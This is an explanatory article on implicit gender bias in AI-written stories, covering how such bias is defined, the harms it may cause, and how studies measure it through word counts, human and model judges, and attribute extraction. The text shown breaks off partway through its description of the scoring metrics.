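# Implicit gender bias in AI-generated stories: what has been tried against it and where it falls short

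## What is implicit gender bias in a generated story, and what harm can it do?

Implicit gender bias in AI-generated stories is a tendency of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write female and male characters differently in ways that can't be seen in any single sentence. The differences mostly follow familiar stereotypes, with more about appearance, warmth and feelings for girls and women, and more about action and ambition for boys and men. Models that reject an openly sexist statement still produce stories with this bias.

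Suppose one parent asks a model for a short bedtime story for "my daughter", and another makes the same request for "my son". Two requests that differ only in one gender cue are matched prompts. The following pair of stories is invented, but a model might write something like it.

> Mira lived beside a wood. She had long brown hair and a kind heart. One evening she found a fox cub shivering in the ferns, so she wrapped it in her scarf and sang until it slept. In the morning its mother came, and Mira cried a little as she waved them home. Everyone in the village loved her.

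> Tom lived beside a wood. He had a map that he had drawn himself. One evening he found a fox cub caught in the brambles, so he cut it free and followed the tracks across the river to its den. In the morning he added the den to his map. Everyone in the village came to him when they were lost.

Nobody would complain about either story, since both children are kind and both cubs get home. But Mira's story mentions her hair and good heart, while Tom's gives him a map. Mira comforts the cub and waits for its mother to solve the problem, whereas Tom solves it himself. The village loves Mira and relies on Tom. Social psychologists describe this contrast in terms of agency (acting, deciding and achieving) and communion (caring, relating and being warm). Tom's story has more agency and Mira's has more communion.

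One such pair doesn't prove bias, since the model might have given Mira the map on another run. The concern arises when the difference keeps recurring, as it did in *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), which sent matched daughter and son prompts to 16 models.

### Explicit and implicit bias

*Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual illustration of the difference between explicit and implicit bias. "Women are weak" is explicit bias, while "Women cry" is implicit because the reader has to infer emotional weakness from crying. In the paper's second example, the explicit version states that women cannot park, and the implicit version describes a man guiding a woman into her parking space without being asked.

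Explicit bias is a stereotype that a text states or endorses openly, so one sentence is enough to show it. Implicit bias is a stereotype carried by choices of role, trait, event or wording, and it is often visible only across many texts. Stories are even less explicit than the statement "women cry", which is still a generalisation about women. Mira's story contains only "Mira cried a little", a fact about one invented child.

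Implicit gender bias can show in a single verb. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), contrasts a woman who "daydreams about being a doctor" with a man who "pursues his dream" of being one. Bias can also show in what a writer thinks needs mentioning. Markedness is the tendency to name or describe a group as a departure from an unstated default, as in "female engineer", where a man would just be called an engineer.

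The word "implicit" comes from psychology, where it describes associations that operate automatically, even in people who sincerely reject them. Psychologists measure these with the Implicit Association Test, which times how fast a person sorts words or pictures into stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pairings. Researchers have built an equivalent for language models, a word association test in which the model pairs names or groups with words and is scored on how often the pairs follow a stereotype. Lin and Li also call implicit bias in models unconscious and automatic, but the evidence does not require that description. Applied to a model, "implicit" describes bias that shows up in patterns across its output, without implying an unconscious mind.

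### Who appears, and how the story portrays them

Studies of bias in fiction measure two things that are easy to confuse. One is the share of characters who are women, men, non-binary or ungendered. The other is portrayal, meaning how a story describes its characters and what they do.

A model can write more female characters and still describe its characters in gender-biased ways. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compares human and machine stories written to prompts modelled on the Pygmalion myth, in which a man makes an artificial woman. The stories from OpenAI's GPT models had more female characters overall than the human ones, and about a quarter of GPT-4's stories included same-sex couples. But both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still described their protagonists in gender-biased ways to an extent. The sample was only 80 machine stories, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the same combination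 has turned up repeatedly since.

The roles characters play also matter, and counting characters can miss them. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2025) collected 500,000 texts from five leading models of 2023, using prompts about school, work and relationships. Some prompts asked for one successful character, such as a student who excels. Others asked for two characters of unequal standing, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. Women, non-binary people and racial minorities were too rare as main characters and too common in the dependent role. The starkest example concerns ethnicity. In Claude 2.0's texts, "Juan" was the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once, so counting the name alone would have made him seem well represented.

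People with different standards of fairness disagree about what the right share would be and how alike the portrayals should be.

### Two kinds of harm

In a 2017 keynote at a large machine learning conference, "The Trouble with Bias", the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished allocative harm from representational harm (Gizmodo, 2017). She, Solon Barocas and co-authors also set out the distinction that year, and *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) made it standard in research on language. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan, from a group. Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or leaves it out, whether or not any decision follows.

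A bedtime story doesn't allocate jobs or other resources, so any harm in the Mira and Tom story is representational. The same habits of wording can do allocative harm elsewhere. Lin and Li reproduce two machine-written reference letters, one praising Kelly's interpersonal skills and the other describing Joseph as a natural leader. An employer might well act on that difference.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as harmful in its own right, which would justify studying stories without appealing to allocative harm. They argue that language helps keep some groups above others by labelling people and passing on beliefs about them. Of the 146 papers they read on bias in language technology, 21% gave allocative harm as one reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They objected that many papers studied stereotypes but cited CV filtering,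 which they had not examined, to justify the work.

This leaves open what the harm consists of. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to define it by separating what a system does with words from the effect in the world. By their definition, a text stereotypes a group when it treats the members as like one another and unlike some other group, and presents the trait in question as a mark of truly belonging. They distinguish this from demeaning a group, which lowers its standing without making any trait a mark of belonging, and from erasure, which denies or flattens socially important differences. They also count positive and neutral stereotypes, which is necessary for the definition to cover a story like Mira's, where everything about the girl is nice.

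The more contestable part of Corvi and colleagues' account is their claim that a stereotyping text entrenches a harmful social hierarchy as soon as a system produces it, just by reproducing a picture of the world that contains the hierarchy. They treat changes in what readers believe or feel as further effects, which may come then or later. On this view, a biased story does harm even if nobody's mind changes. But then no experiment could show that the harm is absent, and a sceptic will reasonably ask for evidence of the further effects before agreeing that much is at stake.

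### How a model writes a story

A language model works by computing, for a given stretch of text, a probability for every word that might come next (strictly for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole story is therefore a product,

P(story) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × P(w₃ | request, w₁, w₂) × …

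where w₁, w₂ and so on are its words. Every factor depends on the request and on all the earlier words. So "daughter" in the request, or "she" in the first line, can shift the odds of everything that follows. The shift at any one word may be tiny. Over a few hundred words it can still decide who gets the scarf and who gets the map.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it by human authors, and so picks up which words tend to go together. The second, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that satisfy raters or rules. Developers can use this stage to discourage sexist statements, and it probably affects fiction as well. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) found that models differed a good deal in how they assigned gender to animal characters,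 even when the models came from the same company. The researchers suspect post-training is the cause, though they could not rule out differences in the original training data.

Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, as the model turns the input text into output probabilities. Some researchers try to reduce bias by changing these numbers while the model runs, a method they call steering.

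A generated story also depends on chance. Software that always chose the most likely word would tend to return the same story for the same request, so it samples from the possible words instead. If the model gives word i a raw score zᵢ, the software makes that word's probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Raising T makes unlikely words more probable. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 continued a sentence about a character called Douloti, taken from a book by Mahasweta Devi, with "he" on one run and "she" on another.

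Each story is thus one draw from a distribution. Implicit bias is a property of the whole distribution, so a reader cannot see it in a single story.

### The human writing behind it

The bias predates AI-generated stories. English-language children's books have too many male characters, especially as protagonists and in active storylines, according to research summarised by Finkley and colleagues. Female human characters became steadily more common over the twentieth century, but female animals did not, and the imbalance persists in popular animal books from this century. This is odd, since some authors reportedly choose animal characters to avoid gender.

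*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites an analysis of events in fairy tales, in which female characters more often did domestic tasks and male characters more often took part in success, failure and aggression. In adult fiction, books by men devote only about a quarter to a third of their character description to women, while books by women come closer to an even split.

The pattern also appears outside old books. In a survey that Finkley and colleagues use as a baseline, 1,327 people finished a short story about a talking animal whose gender the opening left unstated. They made it male in 39.9% of cases and female in 13.4%. The respondents were volunteers recruited by a data journalism site and not a cross-section of the public, but there is no obvious reason to think a more representative sample would reverse the result.

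### The first studies, on GPT-3 and GPT-2

Two papers from 2021 set the pattern for later work. Both concern models that are now very old, and their numbers are history.

To compare GPT-3 with human authors on equal terms, Lucy and Bamman took sentences from 402 contemporary English novels. Each sentence named one main character and contained no "he" or "she". They had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times and compared the results with the passages that followed in the books. They inferred each character's gender from pronouns or, failing that, from titles and first names.

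Male characters outnumbered female ones in both sets. Stories about women leaned towards family, emotions and the body, while stories about men leaned towards politics, war, sport and crime. These differences were modest. For example, the family topic's share was about 1.4 percentage points higher in stories with a female main character. But the differences correlated closely with those in the novels (0.84).

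Lucy and Bamman tested whether the differences arose only because the opening sentences placed women in more domestic scenes. GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a man on one run and a woman on another, so they could pair stories that began with the same sentence. Although the difference for family halved, the differences persisted in 7,334 paired stories, so the model had tied the subject matter to the pronoun.

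They also scored how the text described characters. For power, they represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together, and computed

S(x) = cos(x, ā − b̄)

where x is the vector of an adjective or verb attached to the character, ā is the average vector of a list of words for strength and dominance, and b̄ is the average for weakness, fear and submission. A positive score means that the word lies towards the strong end. Women scored lower on power and higher on appearance, in the paired stories as well. The attempt to correct this is the most interesting part. Openings in which the character did something intellectual raised the scores for intellect, but openings with powerful verbs did not do the same for power. Characters who were not male, even when they began with a powerful verb, still ended up with less power on average than male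 characters in general.

Huang and colleagues studied what stories imply without stating. They trained GPT-2 on about 98,000 very short everyday stories, then had it write 9,796 new ones from titles. They treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist. Among the generated stories whose pronouns made the protagonist's gender clear, 36% had a female protagonist, compared with 42% of the human stories with the same titles.

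Next they replaced every name and pronoun with a neutral placeholder and gave the sentences to COMeT, a program trained to produce commonsense inferences about events. One of their examples is a story about Tina, who makes spaghetti for her boyfriend. They gave COMeT only the fact that a protagonist made spaghetti for character A, and it inferred that the protagonist is friendly and wants to feed someone, and that the other person will be grateful. None of this is in the text, but a human reader would probably infer it too.

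The inferences differed once they were sorted by the hidden gender. Those about women were closer to words for beauty and sexuality, while those about men were closer to words for intellect. Women's motives had more to do with family and the body, and men's with money, power, risk and violence. Women were also more likely to make other characters feel good. The gap between women and men on appearance was wider in GPT-2's stories than in the human ones.

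Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from the inferences alone, and it was right 68% of the time. They take this as a sign of how much the inferences reveal about gender. The result may be weaker than it looks, because always guessing "male" would score about 64% if the test stories had the same proportion of male protagonists as the whole set. They also acknowledge that COMeT may have added stereotypes of its own.

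The papers disagree about intellect. Huang and colleagues found it was associated more with men, while Lucy and Bamman usually found it associated more with women, with no significant difference in the paired stories. The findings on appearance are more consistent. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares stories by GPT-3.5 with human stories from Reddit. In both, female protagonists were associated more with appearance and less with intellect, and the language around them was more pleasant, calmer and less dominant. This suggests that the models mostly learned the bias from human writing.

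### What stories do to readers

Most of the evidence about readers concerns stories that people wrote, and most of those readers were children.

The most direct experiment is in *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). A research assistant read two short stories to each of 336 children aged six to eleven at a North American science centre. Each story was about a boy and a girl who grow up doing what they liked when young. In one version the boys loved maths and the girls loved reading; another swapped the genders; a neutral version was about swimming and tennis. The children then took a child-friendly Implicit Association Test. Those who had heard the stereotyped stories associated maths with boys more strongly than those who had heard either the swapped or the neutral stories. The stories had no significant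 effect on how strongly children associated maths with themselves.

The comparison between stereotyped and swapped stories is solid because the researchers assigned those stories at random. They tested the neutral group later, so the claim that stereotyped stories made matters worse than before has weaker support. The stories were also much blunter than the one about Mira and her scarf, since they set a boy and a girl side by side and followed the contrast into their careers.

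Older experiments mostly tested the opposite, whether books that defy stereotypes can weaken them. *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (Abad and Pruden, 2013) reviews these experiments and finds real but inconsistent effects. Young children who heard about a girl with a dump truck played more with trucks immediately afterwards. First graders who spent a school year with gender-fair reading books judged more activities suitable for everyone. In Zimbabwe, over 73% of girls who read about women in non-traditional careers for a year changed their own career plans, but they still believed that some household tasks belong to women.

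Most of the studies measured only the immediate effect, and in one the change had disappeared within a week. Children sometimes misremembered a counter-stereotyped story so that it fitted the stereotype, even after being corrected. Girls often responded when boys did not, but *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children's Gender Flexibility* cites experiments with television adverts and picture books that influenced both. These findings don't directly show what ordinary stereotyped books do, but they suggest that stories can influence children's ideas about gender, at least briefly and on the story's specific subject.

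Researchers have studied how AI text affects writers more than how it affects readers. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories on a phone keyboard. Most saw word suggestions from a language model set up to follow a stereotype or to defy it. Without suggestions, people wrote 6.3 male doctors for every female one. Suggestions that always pointed to a male doctor made no significant difference, evidently because the writers already held the stereotype. Suggestions that always pointed to a female doctor brought the ratio down to 1.2, and for presidents it fell from 14.7 to 2.4. Even so, in no scenario did the counter-stereotyped version significantly overtake the stereotyped one. These results cover only what people typed, and don't show whether the writers' beliefs changed or whether their readers' would.

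Harm can also mean that people feel insulted, and the best evidence on this comes from image search. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed 600 people a page of search results containing mistakes. Some participants saw mistakes that followed a gender stereotype, such as a photo of a woman wrongly returned for "oven", while others saw mistakes that went against a stereotype or had nothing to do with gender. The researchers then measured beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, including how participants captioned photos, and found no significant differences. They suspect that such effects are too slow and diffuse to show up in a single session.

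The results differed when Wang and colleagues asked another 100 people how personally harmful they found such errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated the stereotyped errors about one point above neutral ones, while men showed no clear difference. In a larger follow-up, men objected more to some errors that violated stereotypes, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers cannot simply minimise whatever people report as harmful, because some of those reports may express hostility to people who break gender norms.

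It is doubtful how far this applies to fiction. The researchers in the ratings study described the errors to participants, but a parent with one story about Mira has no pattern to be offended by. Implicit bias may therefore offend people less than an absurd search result does, but for the same reason readers are not on guard against it.

No study appears to have given AI-written stories to children or adults and measured a change in what the readers believed, wanted or did. Muthukumarana and colleagues say that their results do not establish psychological harm to children, or that models are worse than human authors. Finkley and colleagues note that parents already read their children stories from tools such as Google's Gemini Storybook. A proper test would have to last for months. Some families would get stories as the model writes them, others would get versions with the gender bias edited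 out, and researchers would test the children again well after the stories stopped.

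## How is a bias measured that no single story shows?

Researchers look for a bias that no single story shows by comparing large batches of stories. They give a model many matched prompts about daughters and sons, score each story numerically, and check whether the average scores for the two groups differ by more than chance would produce. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but choosing scores that match what a reader would notice is much harder.

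### Sixty thousand bedtime stories

*Once Upon a Bias* makes a good worked example, because Muthukumarana and colleagues set out each step of their calculation and then checked it against human readers. Each prompt asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words and gave three facts: the storyteller's role, the country the family descends from, and the child's gender. There were 12 roles, from mother and grandfather to nanny and family doctor, and 35 countries. The researchers sent every combination to 16 models five times, which makes

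16 × 35 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 67,200 requests.

They discarded refusals, empty outputs and fragments, and kept 62,873 stories. Ten of the models date from 2024. The rest are newer, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

A context is one model, one country and one storyteller, and within it only the child's gender changes. Keeping the model fixed matters because models differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to gender. In stories for daughters, GPT-OSS 20B used 16.88 agency words per 1,000 and Gemma 3 12B used 45.55. Comparing one model's stories for daughters with the other's stories for sons would mostly measure the difference between the models.

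### From word counts to a ratio

The researchers took lists of agency words and communion words that psychologists had compiled, and counted every match in every story, leaving out words that the sentence negated. For each gender they added up the matches (C) and the total length of the stories in tokens (L), which gives a rate per 1,000 tokens:

ρ = 1000 × C / L

The rate for agency was 32.14 in stories for daughters and 34.88 in stories for sons. The rate for communion was 49.33 for daughters and 46.00 for sons.

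They then took the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

G = ln(ρ_son / ρ_daughter)

G is zero if the rates are equal, positive if the sons' stories have more of the words, and negative if they have fewer. For agency, G is ln(34.88 / 32.14), or about 0.082, and for communion it is ln(46.00 / 49.33), or about −0.070. Because G is a logarithm, a doubling and a halving give values of the same size with opposite signs. The formula 100 × (e^G − 1) converts G to a percentage.

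Pooled figures like these can mislead. If a model that uses a lot of agency words had happened to lose more of its daughter stories in the filtering, the sons would seem to have gained. To guard against this, the researchers also fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts:

ln E[C] = ln L + α + θx

Here E[C] is the expected number of matches for one gender in one context, L is the length of those stories, and x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. Each context has its own baseline α, which accounts for whatever is specific to that model, country and storyteller. θ is the effect of the child's gender. Changing x from −1 to +1 adds θ twice, so the adjusted log ratio is 2θ.

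After adjustment, sons got 8.5% more agency words (estimate 0.082, 95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.089) and 6.7% fewer communion words (estimate −0.069, interval −0.076 to −0.063). The adjustment barely changed the results, as one would hope with such a balanced design.

Finally, they subtracted one log ratio from the other to get a single score for the shift from communion towards agency:

0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151

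The ratio of agency words to communion words was about 16.3% higher in the sons' stories (e^0.151 ≈ 1.163). To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the daughter and son labels among the stories within each context 2,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. Shuffling almost never produced a difference as large as the real one.

### How large the difference is

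The raw counts suggest that a parent would not spot the bias behind the 16.3% figure. Roughly 31,000 stories for each gender contain 187,660 agency words for daughters and 203,607 for sons, or about 6.0 per story against 6.5. Communion words average about 9.2 per story for daughters and 8.6 for sons. On average, then, stories for daughters and sons differ by about half a word of each kind, and both kinds appear in more than 98% of the stories.

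The same average of half a word could arise in different ways. Every story might lean slightly towards the stereotype, or most might be even-handed while one in twenty has a passive heroine whom somebody else rescues. The second case seems worse, at least for the children who get those stories.

The researchers also counted words from narrower dictionaries, and some of the differences were larger.

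| Words for | Daughters, per 1,000 | Sons, per 1,000 | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

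The career figure is the most striking but the least useful, because it rests on only 320 words in the whole collection, and three of the models never used a career word. The morality figure is more informative because it shows hardly any difference in words for goodness, even though the daughters' stories have more words for friendliness.

Of the 16 models, 15 leaned in the stereotyped direction, and the other, the very small Llama 3.2 1B, produced too few valid stories to judge. The lean was statistically significant in all 15 except Mistral 7B, which had the lowest score at 0.025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest at 0.402, meaning that its agency-to-communion ratio was about 49% higher for sons. This result is a reason not to assume that the problem goes away as models improve, though one model is not enough to show that newer models are worse.

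Models can also get similar combined scores for different reasons. GPT-4.1 used about as many agency words for sons as for daughters, but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about the same number of communion words for each. The two models would therefore need different corrections, which the combined score doesn't show.

Each of the five repetitions used about 420 GPT-4.1 stories per gender, and the model's scores were roughly 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. The bias went in the same direction every time, but a researcher who had run only the second repetition would have reported about a fifth of the bias found in the first. An audit with a few hundred stories per model can probably detect a bias of this size, but it can't reliably rank models by it.

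The direction also held for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries when the researchers pooled the models, although some combinations of model and country showed the opposite. The agency difference ranged from almost nothing (0.004) with the Philippines in the prompt to 0.152 with Iran. The storyteller's gender made little difference to agency or communion, but it did affect sociability. Sons got about 11% fewer sociability words than daughters from female storytellers, and about 18% fewer from male ones.

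### Do word counts match what readers notice?

These results show that vocabulary shifts with the child's gender, but not whether the characters' behaviour does too, because a dictionary match doesn't identify who did what. If a dragon acts decisively while the girl hides, the dragon's agency words count towards the daughter's total. The hero may also differ in gender from the child in the prompt.

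Muthukumarana and colleagues asked three people to read 50 matched pairs of stories in full. For each pair, the annotators judged which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family, using a scale from −2 to +2. They agreed well on agency, communion, ability and family, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.76 and 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Work came up in only 13 pairs.

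The researchers then compared the median human judgement with the difference in word counts, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.67 for communion, but only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability. The last three were not clearly different from zero.

Some of this weakness is noise. A story with about six agency words can easily have two more or two fewer by chance, so a single pair is a poor test of any dictionary. But noise is probably not the main cause, because communion words are not much more common and the communion count did far better. A likelier explanation is that a story tends to express warmth through particular words, such as "kind" and "loved", and agency through its plot. Readers of the invented stories about Mira and Tom can see at once that only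 Tom solves the problem himself, but a word count might pick up only a little of this, or none.

The drop in communion words for sons therefore probably reflects something readers would recognise. The rise in agency words is a real difference in language, but it is weak evidence about whether boys in these stories do more, and the true difference in what characters do could be larger or smaller than 8.5%. The combined score's correlation with the human judgements fell in between, at 0.49. The annotators were all aged 18 to 25, with engineering backgrounds and Sinhala as their first language, so other readers might see the stories differently.

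### When can an AI judge replace a human reader?

Reading 60,000 stories by hand is impractical, so an alternative to counting words is to have another model read them. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to a model they call GPT Astra-6. Its agreement with the human median was poor. Weighted kappa, which like alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 across agency, communion, ability and family.

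OpenAI had reported a much better result two years earlier with a much older model. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on whether their names sound female or male. They used GPT-4o to grade pairs of answers to the same request. On 50 pairs, its ratings for harmful gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average rating from a diverse group of crowd workers.

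The gap is probably mainly because the two models had to answer different questions. GPT-4o had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. That requires recognising a familiar pattern. GPT Astra-6 had to decide which of two stories had more agency, and by how much. GPT-4o also did worse when Eloundou and colleagues asked it questions more like this. Its answers' correlation with people's was 0.67 for which answer used more technical terminology and only 0.48 for which used simpler language. When a user had asked for help with the sentence "I are to finish this", GPT-4o rated one of the two corrections as simpler with complete certainty, while people slightly preferred the other.

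The samples also differed. The OpenAI researchers chose their 50 pairs to cover the range of GPT-4o's scores, from strongly stereotyped to strongly reversed. Including many clear cases makes a high correlation easier to get. Two bedtime stories from matched prompts usually differ only slightly, and judges disagree most about slight differences.

The statistics also measure different things. Correlation is high if two sets of ratings rise and fall together, even if one judge is always more extreme, whereas kappa falls if a judge chooses "much more" where people chose "slightly more". So the figure of 0.86 is good evidence that a model can recognise a blatant stereotype in a pair of chatbot answers, but hardly any evidence that it can measure agency in fiction.

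The OpenAI study's grader setup is still useful. When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which gender, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels. Hiding the genders reduced the problem. The researchers also showed each pair of answers in both orders, because the order can affect a model's choice.

They then accounted for chance, much as the story audits did. Suppose a model answers a request for project ideas with education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. Any one of these pairs could look like evidence of bias, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. In this example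 the result is zero, which is correct because the name has no effect on the model's answers.

The choice of grader matters, though its maker seems to matter less. On the same gender ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.84, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.26.

### Describing the hero

Another way to improve on whole-story word counts is to extract only the words that describe the main character. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did this for 5,531 bedtime stories by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. The prompts were worded as requests from a mother, father or parent for a story for a daughter, son or child, and often included the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two annotators listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest.

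Stories for girls had 55.26% more attributes about appearance than stories for boys. This is a relative difference in a fairly small category, as physical traits made up only 12.7% of all traits in the collection. Still, it is far bigger than any well-supported difference in *Once Upon a Bias*, and it fits what researchers found with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The attributes most closely tied to daughters were "hair", "gentle", "imaginative" and "loving". Those for sons included "young", "adventurous", "hero" and "brave". In the full text, "flower", "garden" and "love" were associated with daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" with sons.

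No single word was strongly correlated with the child's gender. The highest correlation was 0.15, for "flower". To test how well the words predict gender together, Rooein and colleagues trained a small neural network to guess from a story whether the prompt had said daughter, son or child. It was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always guessing the most common answer, and 66.0% of the time on GPT-4o's stories. These figures probably overstate the amount of stereotyping. The researchers removed "girl", "boy" and "child" from the text, but they don't mention removing names or pronouns, and a name like Lily makes a story easy to classify even if it contains no stereotypes.

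The stories for daughters were also slightly more alike. Their average similarity in meaning was 52%, compared with 48% for sons, and the daughters' average was higher in all three models. If this holds more widely, girls are getting stories that are less varied as well as different from boys'.

The weak point is extracting the attributes from the stories. Rooein and colleagues report a similarity of 84.5 out of 100 between the two human annotators' lists of attributes, and 75.5 between the human lists and GPT-4o's. But they compared the overall meaning of the lists, and two lists of pleasant adjectives about a child in a bedtime story will look similar even if they share few words. The stories in the study scored only 0.06 out of 1 on a standard test for toxic language, so a toxicity filter would have passed nearly all of them.

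Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, extended the approach to eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. They combined 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parent roles and three options for the child, and ran every combination five times in each language on three open models. That makes 349,920 stories. A larger model, Qwen-3-14B, then extracted the adjectives for the hero, along with details of the setting and culture. For each category of word they computed

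S = ln(P(category | boy) / P(category | girl))

which has the same form as the log ratio in *Once Upon a Bias*.

With the two larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, communal descriptions were more common in stories for girls in every language. The stereotype of boys varied more. Qwen's stories linked boys more with intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama's linked them more with agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish. Qwen's stories for boys also mentioned forests and rivers more often, while its stories for girls more often mentioned kitchens and gardens. Llama's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, so an audit in English alone would not reliably show the bias in the stories a Spanish or Korean family gets.

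The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, had scores close to zero. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the model's limited ability, since it wrote generic stories with a narrow vocabulary. A low bias score is therefore encouraging only if the stories are well written. In Swahili, only 49% of the outputs were in the right language. The researchers excluded the failures, but the small model's remaining Swahili stories had unusually large differences between boys' and girls' adjectives on a second measure, which records any difference in either direction. Such a measure can't distinguish stereotypes from a weak model's erratic output.

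Two people checked the extraction on 800 stories, 100 per language, and judged 85.6% of the extracted traits at least partly supported by the text. They agreed reasonably well (kappa 0.62). They used translation tools for languages they didn't know, which is a worry in a study about subtle differences of wording. The check also covers only traits that the model extracted, so if the model tends to miss bravery in girls, for instance, the check would not reveal it.

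### What happens when the prompt leaves gender out

All of these story audits put the child's gender in the prompt, which suits a study of personalised stories. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) left gender out, specified character traits instead, and looked at which gender the model gave the character. The study used three kinds of ending and 25 traits, most of which psychologists have found that people associate with men (such as assertiveness) or with women (such as empathy). Two OpenAI models and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 148,082 stories from prompts that specified zero, one, two or six traits.

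For each story they counted gendered words, such as names, pronouns and titles, and computed

Gap = (male words − female words) / (all gendered words)

A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that every gendered word is male. With no trait in the prompt, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, so about 72% of its gendered words were male. Three of the other models had similar gaps. The exception was R1-7B, the smallest model, with a gap of −0.06. Its stories also got the lowest quality ratings.

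On average, adding a trait or an ending to the prompt reduced the gap in the four stronger models, to 0.28 for GPT-4o. But stereotypically female traits moved these models' stories towards female words, and stereotypically male traits moved them towards male words, compared with stories without a trait. Two traits of the same type usually had a stronger effect than one, while traits of opposite types tended to cancel out. Across all five models, the shift matched the psychological stereotype 60.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. GPT-4o matched it 64.7% of the time, and larger DeepSeek models matched it more often than smaller ones.

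The direction of these shifts is more trustworthy than their size, because the published averages are hard to reconcile. For R1-70B, adding a single trait lowered the gap by 0.236 on average. But female-stereotyped traits lowered it by 0.225 and male-stereotyped traits raised it, so the few neutral traits and endings would need to have lowered it by far more to produce that average.

The gap measures the share of gendered words, which reflects who appears in a story more than how the story portrays them. If a prompt asks for aggression and the story is full of men, the men may be the aggressors or the victims. Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge this. Their study shows that a trait can influence which gender a model puts in a story, but it doesn't establish which characters have the trait.

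### Why short bias tests don't predict story bias

Generating and analysing thousands of stories is expensive, so developers have usually relied on shorter tests. A typical one gives the model a fragment of text or a multiple-choice question and checks whether the stereotyped answer is more probable. These tests could replace the large story audits if their results predicted how the model writes stories.

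Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, measured gender bias about occupations with a short test and with more realistic writing tasks. The short test covered 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male. They gave each model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic version, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that occupation, usually 30 times per occupation, and recorded whether most of the pronouns in each story were male or female. They did the same for short profiles of imaginary product users and for English-learning exercises.

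They scored each of these tasks in three ways. If p_m and p_f are the probabilities of male and female for an occupation, then

neutrality = average of |p_m − p_f|
skew = average of (p_m − p_f)
stereotype = average of (p_s − p_a)

where p_s is the probability of the gender that dominates the occupation in real life and p_a is the probability of the other. The measures can disagree. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man has no skew if the occupations balance out, but it scores as badly as possible on the other two.

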